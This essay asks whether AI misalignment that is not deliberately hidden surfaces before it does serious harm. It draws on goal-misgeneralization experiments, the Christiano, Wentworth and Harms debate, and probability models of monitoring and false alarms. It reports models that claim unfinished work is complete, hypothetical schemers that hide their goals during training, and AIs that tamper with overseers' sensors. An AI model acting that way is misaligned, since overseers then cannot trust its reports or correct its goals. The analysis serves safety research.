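# Does non-deceptive AI misalignment reveal itself before it does serious harm?

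## Flaws that nobody hides and nobody has seen

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what people intended. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relevant intentions may be those of the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole, depending on the context. For testing and repair, the developers' intentions matter most because developers are the ones who can retrain the system.

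Some harmful outputs have nothing to do with misalignment. A chatbot may tell a joke about death to someone who is at a funeral and has not said so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, classes this as a mistake because the cause is a circumstance the chatbot had no information about, and reserves "misalignment" for harm whose cause lies in the system or its training. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, notes that people often use the word more loosely, for both simple errors and strategic misbehaviour.

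An unintended goal can get past developers' testing before release and their monitoring afterwards in two ways. In strategic concealment, the system behaves well because people are or may be watching, and it wants to protect its unintended goal from correction. In non-deceptive misalignment, the system does not strategically hide its goal or disposition, but developers miss it because no situation so far has brought it out. Eliciting a disposition means creating a situation in which it shows in behaviour.

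Optimists expect non-deceptive misalignment to show up in ordinary use, while the stakes are low and it is easy to fix. Critics answer that people can't look for a failure they haven't thought of.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well AI agents cope with levels they have never played. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. In each level, the character starts at the far left and must get past hazards that kill it on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A program can generate any number of different levels, but the coin is always at the end.

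Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skillfully, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had no error, since it gave ten points for the coin and nothing for anything else, but the agents had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

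The failure is easier to overlook than the story suggests. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training still picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. The baseline agent picked it up in 55.50%, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. Anyone who saw only the success rate could have mistaken the trained agent for one that pursued the coin but played poorly.

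With the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, even a perfect record of the agent's behaviour would not have shown whether its goal was to touch the coin or to reach the end. The best way to play is the same for both goals, so two agents that differ in this way can make identical moves through a million levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both in every situation available for training. The paper proves that training in such an environment can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the two goals conflict badly in some other situation and the training method does not favour some optimal agents over others. The theorem establishes only that this can happen. Which goal an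 agent acquires depends on what its network learns most easily.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the component inside the agent that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate rose sharply at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. But to find this out they had to show it scenes without a coin, so this method also depended on someone thinking to change the coin.

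When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. The researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they had set out to produce this failure.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also fitted its behaviour in training. The definition does not require the system to have inner desires, and it excludes systems that simply break. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability. But when they replaced the expert with a partner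 that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner and kept incurring penalties, which was goal misgeneralization.

Some failures of this kind are obvious even without a theory of goals. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked arithmetic examples. Each had two unknown quantities, whose values the model had to get from the user. Given 6 + 2, the model responded, "What's 6?"

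It is uncertain how much of the misbehaviour of today's general-purpose systems comes from goal misgeneralization. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found little evidence that it was a major cause of misalignment in them. The 2026 edition still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the coin example, and lists it beside goal misspecification, in which the goal people set is a poor stand-in for what they want. Both problems can produce non-deceptive misalignment.

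Researchers can build this effect into a language model. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to play two roles. One role answers quiz questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B; the other does the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to A-labelled questions only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident, but it does show that a model can improve on every test its developer runs while it stops answering the same questions elsewhere.

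### Four steps from a failure to its correction

Iterative alignment means making AI systems safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. It usually begins with low-stakes deployment, where a single failure does little or reversible harm, and moves on to higher-stakes uses as developers fix the problems they find. The DeepMind plan describes this as the strategy behind self-driving cars, though it recommends it there for preventing mistakes rather than misalignment. Shah and colleagues want developers to monitor AI systems in use for goal misgeneralization as well, "ideally before it becomes catastrophic".

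Before anyone can correct a flaw, a failure has to occur, someone or something has to record it, someone has to notice it, and someone has to understand it. These are the steps to discovery, and the loop can stop at any of them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant acquired the goal of booking restaurants, when it should have learned to book whatever Alice prefers. Their example extends easily to all four steps:

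1. Before the pandemic, Alice wants restaurants and gets them. No failure occurs, and a test on her old diary would not produce one.
2. The pandemic comes and the assistant books a table. Alice rings the restaurant to cancel and sets up a video call herself. The developer's records show a successful booking.
3. Suppose the records do include the cancellation. It sits among thousands of others from the same month, and nobody asks about it.
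4. An engineer does ask, decides that the assistant has an outdated list of which restaurants are open, and updates the list. The assistant now books restaurants that are open.

The last of these may be the worst outcome, since the engineer stops investigating and the goal remains. The failure in CoinRun also took extra work to understand, because agents that ran past the coin might have been heading either to the right or for the wall at the end of every level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent went through it and kept going all 114 times.

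The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work. It also warns against relying much on a clean test result, because testers often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources.

Correction can fall short even when all four steps succeed. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose behaviour depended on the year attached to each task. Further training on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Training on 2026 tasks then fixed the 2026 problem without improving its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer with such a model would find and fix a real flaw every year, but the model would underperform again on the next year's tasks.

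### General and specific hypotheses

The hypothesis that the agent may have learned some stand-in for the coin is general. It describes a kind of failure, but a tester can't tell from it what to build. For that, the tester needs a specific hypothesis, such as "If the coin lies halfway along the level, the agent will run past it", which describes a behaviour and the setting in which to look for it.

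A general hypothesis of this sort is reasonable for almost any trained system, so it narrows the search very little. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training: there is no pandemic, no major world war, and clean water is cheap in rich countries. A goal may depend on any of them. In CoinRun the coin was always in the same position, but there was also always one coin, a left-to-right level and a solid end wall. If twenty such features can each either stay as they were in training or change, a tester faces more than a million combinations. Most will be harmless, and the tester cannot tell from the general hypothesis which ones are harmful.

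A finding about one system also may not hold for the next. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually counted for more than colour.

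Brown and Young nonetheless give some reason to think that specific hypotheses need not come from luck. They put 108 agents through different training histories and then tested each one on 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had not seen in training. When they fitted a single score per object to some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Goals from an early stage of training often survived a later stage with a different target. They used these regularities to build a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model works in a toy world, and it predicts preferences over colour and shape because Brown and Young chose to vary those features.

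The difference between the two kinds of hypothesis also matters in practice. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research about heavy use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes using one AI to review another's work. The reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless their instructions named the type of cheating to look for. This is one user's experience without a controlled comparison, but it is what we would expect if "something may be wrong here" gives a reviewer little help in deciding where to look.

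### What counts as hidden, and what counts as revealed

The CoinRun agent has no concept of testers, so it conceals nothing from them. Shah and colleagues also describe a very capable system that has an unwanted goal and knows people may shut it down if it misbehaves. During training, it would act exactly like the system its designers wanted. They treat this as a special case of goal misgeneralization, but it is also strategic concealment. A system with the same wrong goal can therefore be deceptive or not, depending on whether it acts to protect that goal.

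Some models fall between the two because they hide mistakes but don't conceal a goal. Redwood Research describes Opus models that would skip the harder parts of a long task and report the whole task as finished. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. Redwood attributes this to habits that training rewarded, and doubts that any coherent misaligned goal or intentional sabotage lay behind it. If that is right, the case counts as non-deceptive misalignment even though the models mislead their users, because "non-deceptive" refers to whether a system hides its goal. Misleading reports about the work still make failures harder to notice.

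Here, a flaw "reveals itself" when someone able to act on it recognises it, and the question is whether that happens before the flaw does serious harm. Counting any visible trace would make the optimists right by definition, since the harm itself is visible, while requiring the flaw to be plain to the first person who meets it would make them wrong almost automatically. Alice, who grumbles and makes her own video call, cannot retrain the assistant, but its developer can. The detection lag is the time between a failure's first occurrence and its recognition by someone who can act on it. A lag of weeks or months may do no lasting damage if early failures are small, but if the first failure is itself the serious harm, only a test can reveal the flaw in time.

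## The argument that such flaws surface, and the reply that nobody knows where to look

No single author sets out the optimistic case in full. Its four premises come from different people, several of whom are far from optimistic about AI overall:

1. A system that isn't hiding a flaw does nothing to stop people from finding it.
2. Wide use puts a system into far more situations than any laboratory can.
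3. Mild versions of a failure come before severe ones.
4. People can fix the problems they see.

If all four premises hold, a non-deceptive flaw will show up somewhere in ordinary use while the damage is still small, and developers will correct it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, rejects that conclusion but grants the last premise, that people can probably fix problems they can see and iterate on, so the dispute is mostly about whether they will see them.

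### Why an unhidden flaw might show itself

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines "schemers", systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25% chance that standard training methods would turn a goal-directed system that understands its own situation into a schemer. He considers schemers more worrying than other misaligned systems, partly because they work against the tests meant to expose them. Suppose instead that a model trained to help scientists has learned to follow its curiosity, even when this means being dishonest or causing harm, and that it cares about nothing beyond the current task. Such a model isn't trying to hide its flaw, just as "planes aren't trying to deceive you about when they will crash," in Carlsmith's words. A tester who offers it a chance to satisfy its curiosity dishonestly will see it take the chance, even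 if it knows that training will penalise this.

That tester already had curiosity in mind, though. Carlsmith recognises that "humans still need to figure out what tests to run" and must be willing to pay for them. Covering enough situations may be hard and expensive. It helps that developers need good behaviour only in the situations a system will meet, which are far fewer than the ones people could imagine. Carlsmith also accepts that a system that never schemed in training could become dangerous later, when it gains new options or moves far from the conditions it trained in. This worries Carlsmith less because such a system is unlikely to have sabotaged its developers' safety work in the meantime.

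So an unhidden flaw will show once the right situation arises, and wide use is supposed to supply that situation. AI companies are the main advocates of this idea. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company changed its approach. It now expects AI to improve continuously, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company does not assume theory can predict every alignment problem, and wants to test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. After two years of giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI found that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. Misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment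 in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) repeats the argument, after limited internal use of a model exposed failures that the company's evaluations had missed.

OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an interest in believing this. The surprise about misuse is still good evidence that use turns up problems nobody predicted, but it is weaker evidence about wrong goals. People who misuse a model are looking for ways to make it serve their purposes, whereas nobody is looking for ways to further a goal that the model picked up by accident. Wide use also covers only the world as it is now. A million diaries from 2019 would have shown Alice's assistant booking restaurants for people who wanted to eat out. OpenAI admits a related limit at the end of its statement: "We don't even have all the questions."

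### Small failures first

The premise that mild failures precede severe ones comes mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. Christiano argues that training keeps selecting for impressive work, so before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, there will be systems that do something slightly less impressive, and people can study those.

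In the comments on *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano applied similar reasoning to misbehaviour, such as an AI learning to tamper with its overseers' sensors so that everything looks fine. He argued that most plausible routes to this pass through intermediate stages with hints of tampering, which a weaker AI could recognise and training could then penalise. He expects this approach to fail eventually, but quite late. Matthew Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), concludes that if AI progress roughly follows past trends, developers can notice during deployment that a system is pursuing something they did not intend, and shut it down. The harm would look less like sudden world domination and more like a bad product rollout, such as that of Windows Vista.

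Most of this is evidence that capabilities grow gradually, and it doesn't follow that harm does. A weaker system with the same wrong goal will do less damage, but it gives a warning only if it meets a situation that brings the goal out. Neither a clumsy CoinRun agent nor an expert one shows that it ignores the coin while the coin stays at the end of the level. If a system first meets a revealing situation after people have put it in charge of something important, the first failure anyone sees will be severe. The premise is more plausible for failures with common triggers, because each generation of systems will meet them.

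### When fixing things as they come up is enough

Christiano has also worked out conditions under which developers would not need foresight. A situation is low-stakes, in Christiano's sense, if people care little about any small number of decisions and mainly about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the world changes in such a situation, the system performs badly until developers retrain it on what happened, and its poor performance in the meantime does little harm.

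The mathematics comes from the theory of online learning, which deals with systems that keep learning while in use. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, within some constant multiple of ρk√T, without anyone having to predict what will go wrong. The limit on the average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows, falling to a tenth of its size after a hundred times as many decisions.

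The proof covers only a well-behaved class of learning problems that excludes neural networks, though Christiano expects, on less formal grounds, that something similar holds for them. The argument also depends on two conditions that matter more here. The damage a system can do before retraining takes effect, roughly ρk, must be small compared with everything at stake, and the score that developers use in retraining must reflect what people care about. Wentworth's examples cast doubt on both conditions.

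### Problems that training hides

Wentworth agrees that iterative design works in most technical fields. Two familiar reasons it might fail for AI are that capabilities might jump suddenly and that a system might deceive its developers. Most of the essay is about other reasons, which apply even if no system tries to deceive anyone.

In one example, a software executive worries about the number of errors on a dashboard. The executive pays developers for changes that reduce error messages and docks their pay for changes that increase them. The developers respond by removing the messages. The software now fails silently, customers are no better off, and the product probably gets worse over time because nobody sees the problems.

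Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the ones they like more common, has the same effect. If the judges consistently overlook some kind of error, training will remove the errors they catch and leave the ones they miss, or even favour those that make an answer look better. This can happen without the model knowing what the judges overlook. It seriously qualifies the premise that an unhidden flaw does nothing to stop people from finding it, because training has already selected for flaws that are hard to see. Redwood Research's account of Opus models that reported unfinished work as complete, out of habits that training had rewarded, may describe a mild case.

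The same thing can happen when developers correct a flaw they have found. Wentworth thinks one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail is that an organisation sees a problem and trains until it no longer sees it, without fixing the cause. For models that pursue reward, Carlsmith adds a worse possibility, which is that simply training away the bad behaviour a test revealed may teach the model to be more careful about when it shows its goals. An attempt to fix a non-deceptive flaw would then have produced strategic concealment.

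An obvious reply is that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that important problems often become public only when a disaster occurs, and that humanity has survived because it was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology. This is a rather speculative defence of the claim about extinction. It is a stronger objection to the optimists' claim that flaws reveal themselves before serious harm, since a flaw that people recognise because of a disaster has already done serious harm.

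Still, training can only select against evidence that enters the training signal. A developer who keeps some checks out of it, such as a set of complaints or an outside tester's results, can compare them with the scores the model was trained on. If the scores improve while the complaints continue, the developer can tell that something is wrong without having known what to look for. This protection depends on the developer's discipline, because if engineers adjust the model until the complaints stop, the complaints become part of the training signal too.

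### The generator that nobody asked about

Another of Wentworth's examples involves no bad training. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works as advertised, the user shares the plans online, and soon the world has clean power. But the generator is easy to turn into a bomb, so anyone can now build a thermonuclear weapon at home. The model would have confirmed this danger if the user had thought to ask about it.

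Whether the model in this story is misaligned depends on what its developers wanted. It answers honestly and does what the user requested. If its developers wanted a tool that deals only with the question it is given, the model is working as intended and the human forgot to ask something. But developers would more likely want an assistant that warns people about grave dangers it knows of. In that case the model has a disposition they did not intend and makes no effort to hide it, so this is non-deceptive misalignment.

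On this second reading, the example supports the optimists more than it first appears to. A model that doesn't volunteer dangers will presumably also fail to mention that two cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. Some user or tester will notice that omission long before anyone asks for a fusion generator. The generator's particular hazard would stay unknown, but the habit of leaving out dangers would show up in everyday use, and developers could train the model to mention risks in general. A commenter on the essay suggested that the user could instead have asked a broader question, whether sharing the plans was a good idea, which doesn't require thinking of bombs.

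The difficulty with the stakes is harder to answer. The user believed they were publishing plans for a household appliance. Nobody can take plans back once they are on the internet, so this one decision could do enormous harm, yet everyone involved thought it was minor. In Christiano's terms, they were badly wrong about ρ. People who begin with low-stakes deployment can't tell which uses are low-stakes without some idea of what could go wrong.

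Sometimes they can limit the damage without knowing much about the system's goals. An agent with a budget of ten dollars and no internet access can't do much harm, whatever its goals are. Such limits are an optimist's best answer to the generator, because they restrict the effects of the system's behaviour instead of relying on a prediction of it. They work less well for information, because a design, a piece of advice or a scientific result has its effects after it leaves the system, when it is used by people who are under no such restriction.

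### Whether an AI could supply the missing question

Perhaps another AI could have proposed the question that the fusion model's user didn't know to ask. Wentworth replies with the story of a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord watches his enemy stretch a cloth over a hole, pile dung on it, run water through the pile, and mix what comes out with coal and brimstone. To the lord, this looks strange but no more dangerous than a ritual.

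An AI adviser could tell the lord that the powder will explode, but the lord knows no chemistry. If a second adviser says that the ritual lets the enemy see the castle from afar, he can't tell which to believe. Letting the two argue doesn't help, because he doesn't know enough to judge their arguments. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be mixing explosives in his own yard, following a procedure he doesn't understand on the word of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

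The example shows that a warning is of little use to someone who can't evaluate it. But the lord is much better off than the owner of the generator, because he has a specific hypothesis and can test it with a pinch of powder and a long fuse. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that checking an answer is much easier than producing one in almost every field, and gunpowder fits that rule better than Wentworth's telling suggests. Warnings remain difficult when there is no easy, small-scale test for them, as with "This will make your grandchildren slightly more aggressive" or Wentworth's own example of leaded gasoline.

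It also matters why the adviser might be wrong. In the comments, Wentworth worries that an iterative process has to survive its own mistakes, and that acting once on malicious advice could break it for good. That danger comes from an adviser that conceals its malice. An adviser with non-deceptive flaws will sometimes be mistaken and will have blind spots, but it won't choose its errors to do damage. Several advisers with different training may catch some of what the others miss, though they may share blind spots if their developers trained them in similar ways.

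A more ordinary difficulty is that an AI can suggest too many problems to investigate. Suppose it lists a thousand possible dangers of a household generator, including the one nobody had thought to ask about. Someone must still decide which to check first. Redwood's AI reviewers often missed cheating unless their instructions named the type, which suggests that current systems don't reliably pick out the right suspicion on their own. So an AI can help turn a general hypothesis into specific ones, but people will still need quick tests and a way to rank the suggestions.

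### Goals that nobody can score

For the deepest objection, Wentworth quotes Christiano's *What failure looks like*. If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try different approaches, see which ones work and improve. But Christiano claims that helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants, "can't be done by trial and error". You can see from Bob's vote whether you persuaded him, but not whether you helped him.

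Christiano gives other such pairs. Police can reduce reported crime or prevent crime, and an adviser can reduce a client's feeling of uncertainty or increase the client's knowledge. In each pair, the first goal is easy to measure over a short period. If developers train an AI on the first goal, it may get steadily better at it while drifting away from the second. For a while, they can notice the drift and improve the measure. In Christiano's scenario, the overall system eventually becomes too complex for people to keep up with, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

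The second condition on low-stakes learning fails here. Under a flawed score, the failure counts as a success, so retraining on more data makes the system better at producing such failures instead of gradually fixing them. The first of the four steps to discovery has happened many times, and the records contain plenty of evidence, but the evidence looks like success. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines developers who train AI to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. Such systems would probably avoid killing people, but the videos would still look fine once things had gone badly wrong.

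Only some non-deceptive misalignment comes from goals that can't be measured. Those cases are a problem of goal misspecification, whereas the CoinRun failure occurred even though the reward was correct. Many everyday tasks have goals that can be only partly measured. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but whether another engineer will be able to maintain it in five years is much harder to score. Outsiders can sometimes supply a better measure afterward, as when an auditor surveys victims instead of counting police reports, but only if they already suspect the first measure.

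Christiano also gives this problem less weight than Wentworth does. A commenter on Wentworth's essay found it odd to support a claim of near-certain failure by quoting someone much less pessimistic. In 2019, Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Noticing and searching

The claim that "nobody can search for a failure they haven't thought of" is about deliberate search, not discovery in general. Wentworth grants that observation can draw attention to issues people had ignored. The problem arises when "the failure mode does not happen in testing".

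A user can notice a failure without any hypothesis about misalignment, because they only need to see that they didn't get what they wanted. Nobody had to suspect Gopher of a particular flaw to be puzzled when it asked for the value of 6. The real advantage of wide use is that millions of people test a system against their own expectations, without a developer having to design the tests.

The advantage depends on whether the users can tell good results from bad ones. Wentworth accepts a version of this in the comments on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms's answer to the essay. Wentworth writes there that market feedback can keep a field honest as long as a fair share of its customers can recognise problems. People are good at noticing that a chatbot can't add, but worse at noticing a subtle error in legal advice, which they asked for because they don't know the law.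 Wentworth similarly argues that someone who knows little about software can't easily tell good engineers from bad ones, and so can't learn to choose better engineers by trial and error.

So the critics' argument is weak when a failure happens often and annoys a competent user, but strong when the triggering situation has never arisen, because someone then has to think of that situation and create it. The argument is also strong when the result of the failure looks like success. Both of these conditions can hold at once, as they did for Alice's assistant.

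### Between working and failing

Wentworth divides possible futures into those where iterative design works for alignment and those where it fails. He argues that humanity probably survives in the first kind, so people who want to improve its chances should concentrate on the second. One commenter called this a false dichotomy, because human feedback fixes some problems and hides others. Iteration may work to varying degrees, with humanity surviving above some threshold. A technique that moves us part of the way there is worth having unless the threshold is out of reach.

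Wentworth replied that a great deal of iteration happens whether or not safety researchers are involved, as customers complain, companies hire testers, and engineers fix bugs. Extra iteration from safety researchers would make the difference only if this ordinary effort fell just short, and Wentworth thinks a narrow success or failure is very unlikely. The commenter pointed out that Wentworth also put the chance that iteration fails for advanced AI close to 1, which is a different view from expecting either clear success or clear failure.

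The commenter is right about the narrower question of whether flaws reveal themselves in time. Some flaws surface and others don't, so knowing which methods bring out more of them is useful. Wentworth's confidence in ordinary effort is also in tension with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which argues that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it until it is too late. Customers push companies to fix only the flaws that have already caused trouble.

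But a spectrum of failures can still end in catastrophe. Another commenter observed that iteration may well lead to a solution eventually, but that an irreversible catastrophe limits the number of attempts. The problem also changes as systems become more capable, so the attempts aren't all at the same task. Developers need to detect a flaw before it becomes dangerous.

Harms tries to imagine iteration going as well as it could. The goal is a fully corrigible AI, roughly one that supports human efforts to correct it or shut it down. The project starts with Yunna, a fictional system about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together, whose training has made it imperfectly corrigible. Specialists examine its internal workings, security experts try to break its containment, and its overseers set traps for it. Harms thinks this project would probably fail but can't see why it must,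 whereas Wentworth is sure it would.

Harms gives rough odds that each kind of problem would ruin the attempt: 25% for sudden jumps in capability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for and how to measure it. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms presents the numbers as thinking out loud, and they deserve no more weight than that. If deception and hidden problems were impossible, the chance of success would rise only to 22.5%. Ruling out deception alone would raise it less, since the 50% also covers problems that training hides without any intent. Someone who shares Harms's intuitions should therefore expect much of the danger to remain even if no AI were deceptive.

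Harms and Wentworth also disagree about how much behaviour can reveal. Harms describes a beaver that seems to build dams to stop the sound of running water. If you put it beside a loudspeaker playing that sound and it tries to dam the loudspeaker, you have learned something about what it wants without looking inside its head. Wentworth replies that when people use something they can observe to study something they can't, they usually misunderstand how the two are connected. They may be as likely to revise their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one.

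CoinRun offers some support for both. Someone who looked only at the agents' success rate could easily have made the kind of mistake Wentworth has in mind, and more careful experiments could correct it. But those experiments, like the loudspeaker, came from people who already had a specific hypothesis.

### What would count in favour of each side

Counting the flaws people have found would settle very little, because the count leaves out the flaws they have missed. How each flaw was found is more informative. If the first reports tend to come from users who had no theory about the system, and developers recognise the problem within days, the optimists are right about that type of flaw. If the evidence was in the developer's logs for months before someone guessed what to look for, the critics are right about it, even though the flaw did eventually surface.

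A serious failure is a reason to check whether earlier, weaker systems showed the same failure in a milder form. If they did and someone acted on it, that supports the whole optimistic argument. If they did but nobody understood it, then small failures came first without helping anyone prevent the serious one. A severe failure with no precursor, in a system that had already been widely used, would be strong evidence against the optimists.

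Repairs also provide evidence, since a fix that holds in situations the developers never used for retraining suggests that they found the cause. Wentworth's example of the software executive fits better when the same problem returns in a slightly different setting, or when it disappears from the developer's scores while outsiders still run into it.

None of these histories includes a flaw that is still undiscovered. To learn how often searchers miss flaws, researchers have to plant one in a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is. If those people regularly succeed, not knowing what to look for is much less of an obstacle than the critics believe.

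## What probability theory says about failures not yet seen

If developers test a system n times and see no failures, they can rule out high failure rates, but they can't conclude that it never fails. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value that gives a clean run only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n.

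Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 1%. After a million test conversations without a failure, an AI developer can be equally confident that fewer than three conversations in a million will fail.

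Even at three failures per million conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have 300 failures a day. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per conversation would occur about ten times a day, but the million tests would have only about a 9.5% chance (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000) of showing it at least once. Developers would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to 10⁻⁷, and the service handles that many conversations in about seven hours. If each failure does little harm, a day of public use is a far easier way to find it than more testing.

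The bound holds only for situations like the ones in the sample. If a CoinRun agent completed a million levels with the coin at the end, its developers could truthfully report a failure rate below three in a million, but that figure would no longer apply once the coin moved. If a share s of future situations is new, and nobody knows how the system behaves in them, the best bound on the overall failure rate after n clean tests is roughly 3/n + s. With a million clean tests and one new situation in every thousand, the second term is more than 300 times as large as the first, and more tests of the old kind would not reduce it.

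How much a clean record shows also depends on how well people looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was whenever a trial reports none. If observers recognise only a fraction r of failures, the bound rises to 3/(rn). At r = 1%, a million clean conversations give the same bound as ten thousand in which every failure would be recognised. For failures that look like successes to everyone who sees them, r is zero and the record gives no bound.

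### Whether a warning comes before serious harm

The optimists also need people to recognise a mild failure before a serious one occurs. Suppose mild cases arise at random at an average rate λ, people recognise each one with probability d, and serious cases arise independently at rate μ. Recognised warnings then arrive at rate dλ. The chance that none has arrived by time t is e^(−dλt), and the first serious case falls at time t with probability density μe^(−μt). Multiplying the two and integrating over all t gives the probability that serious harm comes first:

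μ / (μ + dλ)

If mild cases are a thousand times as common as serious ones and people recognise every mild case, the chance that serious harm comes first is about 0.1%. The chance rises to 9% if they recognise one mild case in a hundred, and to 50% if they recognise one in a thousand. If only high-stakes settings trigger the flaw, there are no mild cases, so serious harm is certain to come first.

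The odds that a warning comes before a disaster depend only on the ratio of λ to μ. Doubling the number of users doubles both rates, so wider use alone makes warnings and disasters arrive sooner without changing those odds. Starting with low-stakes tasks improves the odds because it keeps μ low while mild cases accumulate, as long as those tasks can trigger the flaw.

Developers also need time to make a repair after the first recognised warning. If the repair takes time L, the probability of avoiding serious harm until it is finished is dλ/(μ + dλ) × e^(−μL), where μ is the rate of serious cases, λ is the rate of mild ones, and d is the probability of recognising a mild case. With an average of one serious case and a thousand mild ones a year, perfect recognition and a three-month repair, the risk of serious harm is about 22%, nearly all of it during the repair.

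The formula is probably too favourable to the optimists in one respect, because it treats each mild case as an independent chance for someone to notice the problem. Whatever kept people from recognising the first case often keeps them from recognising the rest. If the developer's records show every restaurant booking as a success, for example, the developer is no more likely to recognise the problem with a thousand assistants like Alice's than with one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will recognise every case and a 50% chance that they will recognise none, because the right idea hasn't occurred to anyone. The average d is 0.5, for which the formula gives a risk of 0.2%, but the true risk is slightly over 50%.

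### What false alarms cost

Developers can try to raise d by having an automatic monitor read every conversation. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. If ten of a day's 100 million conversations are failures, it will flag nine of them and about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 11,000 is correct. At a minute per flag, checking them all would take more than 200 people working full time.

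Even if its monitor flags 90% of failures, a company that can check only 100 randomly chosen flags a day will recognise each failure with a probability of about 0.0009. If mild cases are a thousand times as common as serious ones, the race formula then gives a 53% chance that serious harm comes first.

Doctors have the same difficulty with rare diseases. In an example from *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, a condition affects one person in 250,000. If the test gives a false positive for one in 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Researchers could easily overlook this false-positive rate, because such a test has more than a one-in-three chance of giving no false positives among 13,000 healthy people. By the rule of three, a developer needs 30 million harmless conversations without a false alarm to show that a monitor's false-positive rate is below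 10⁻⁷.

A second monitor with the same error rates, checking only what the first one flagged, would leave about eight true failures and 100 false alarms a day, which one person could review in a morning. But this works only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, and a harmless conversation that one AI model wrongly flags may well be flagged by another.

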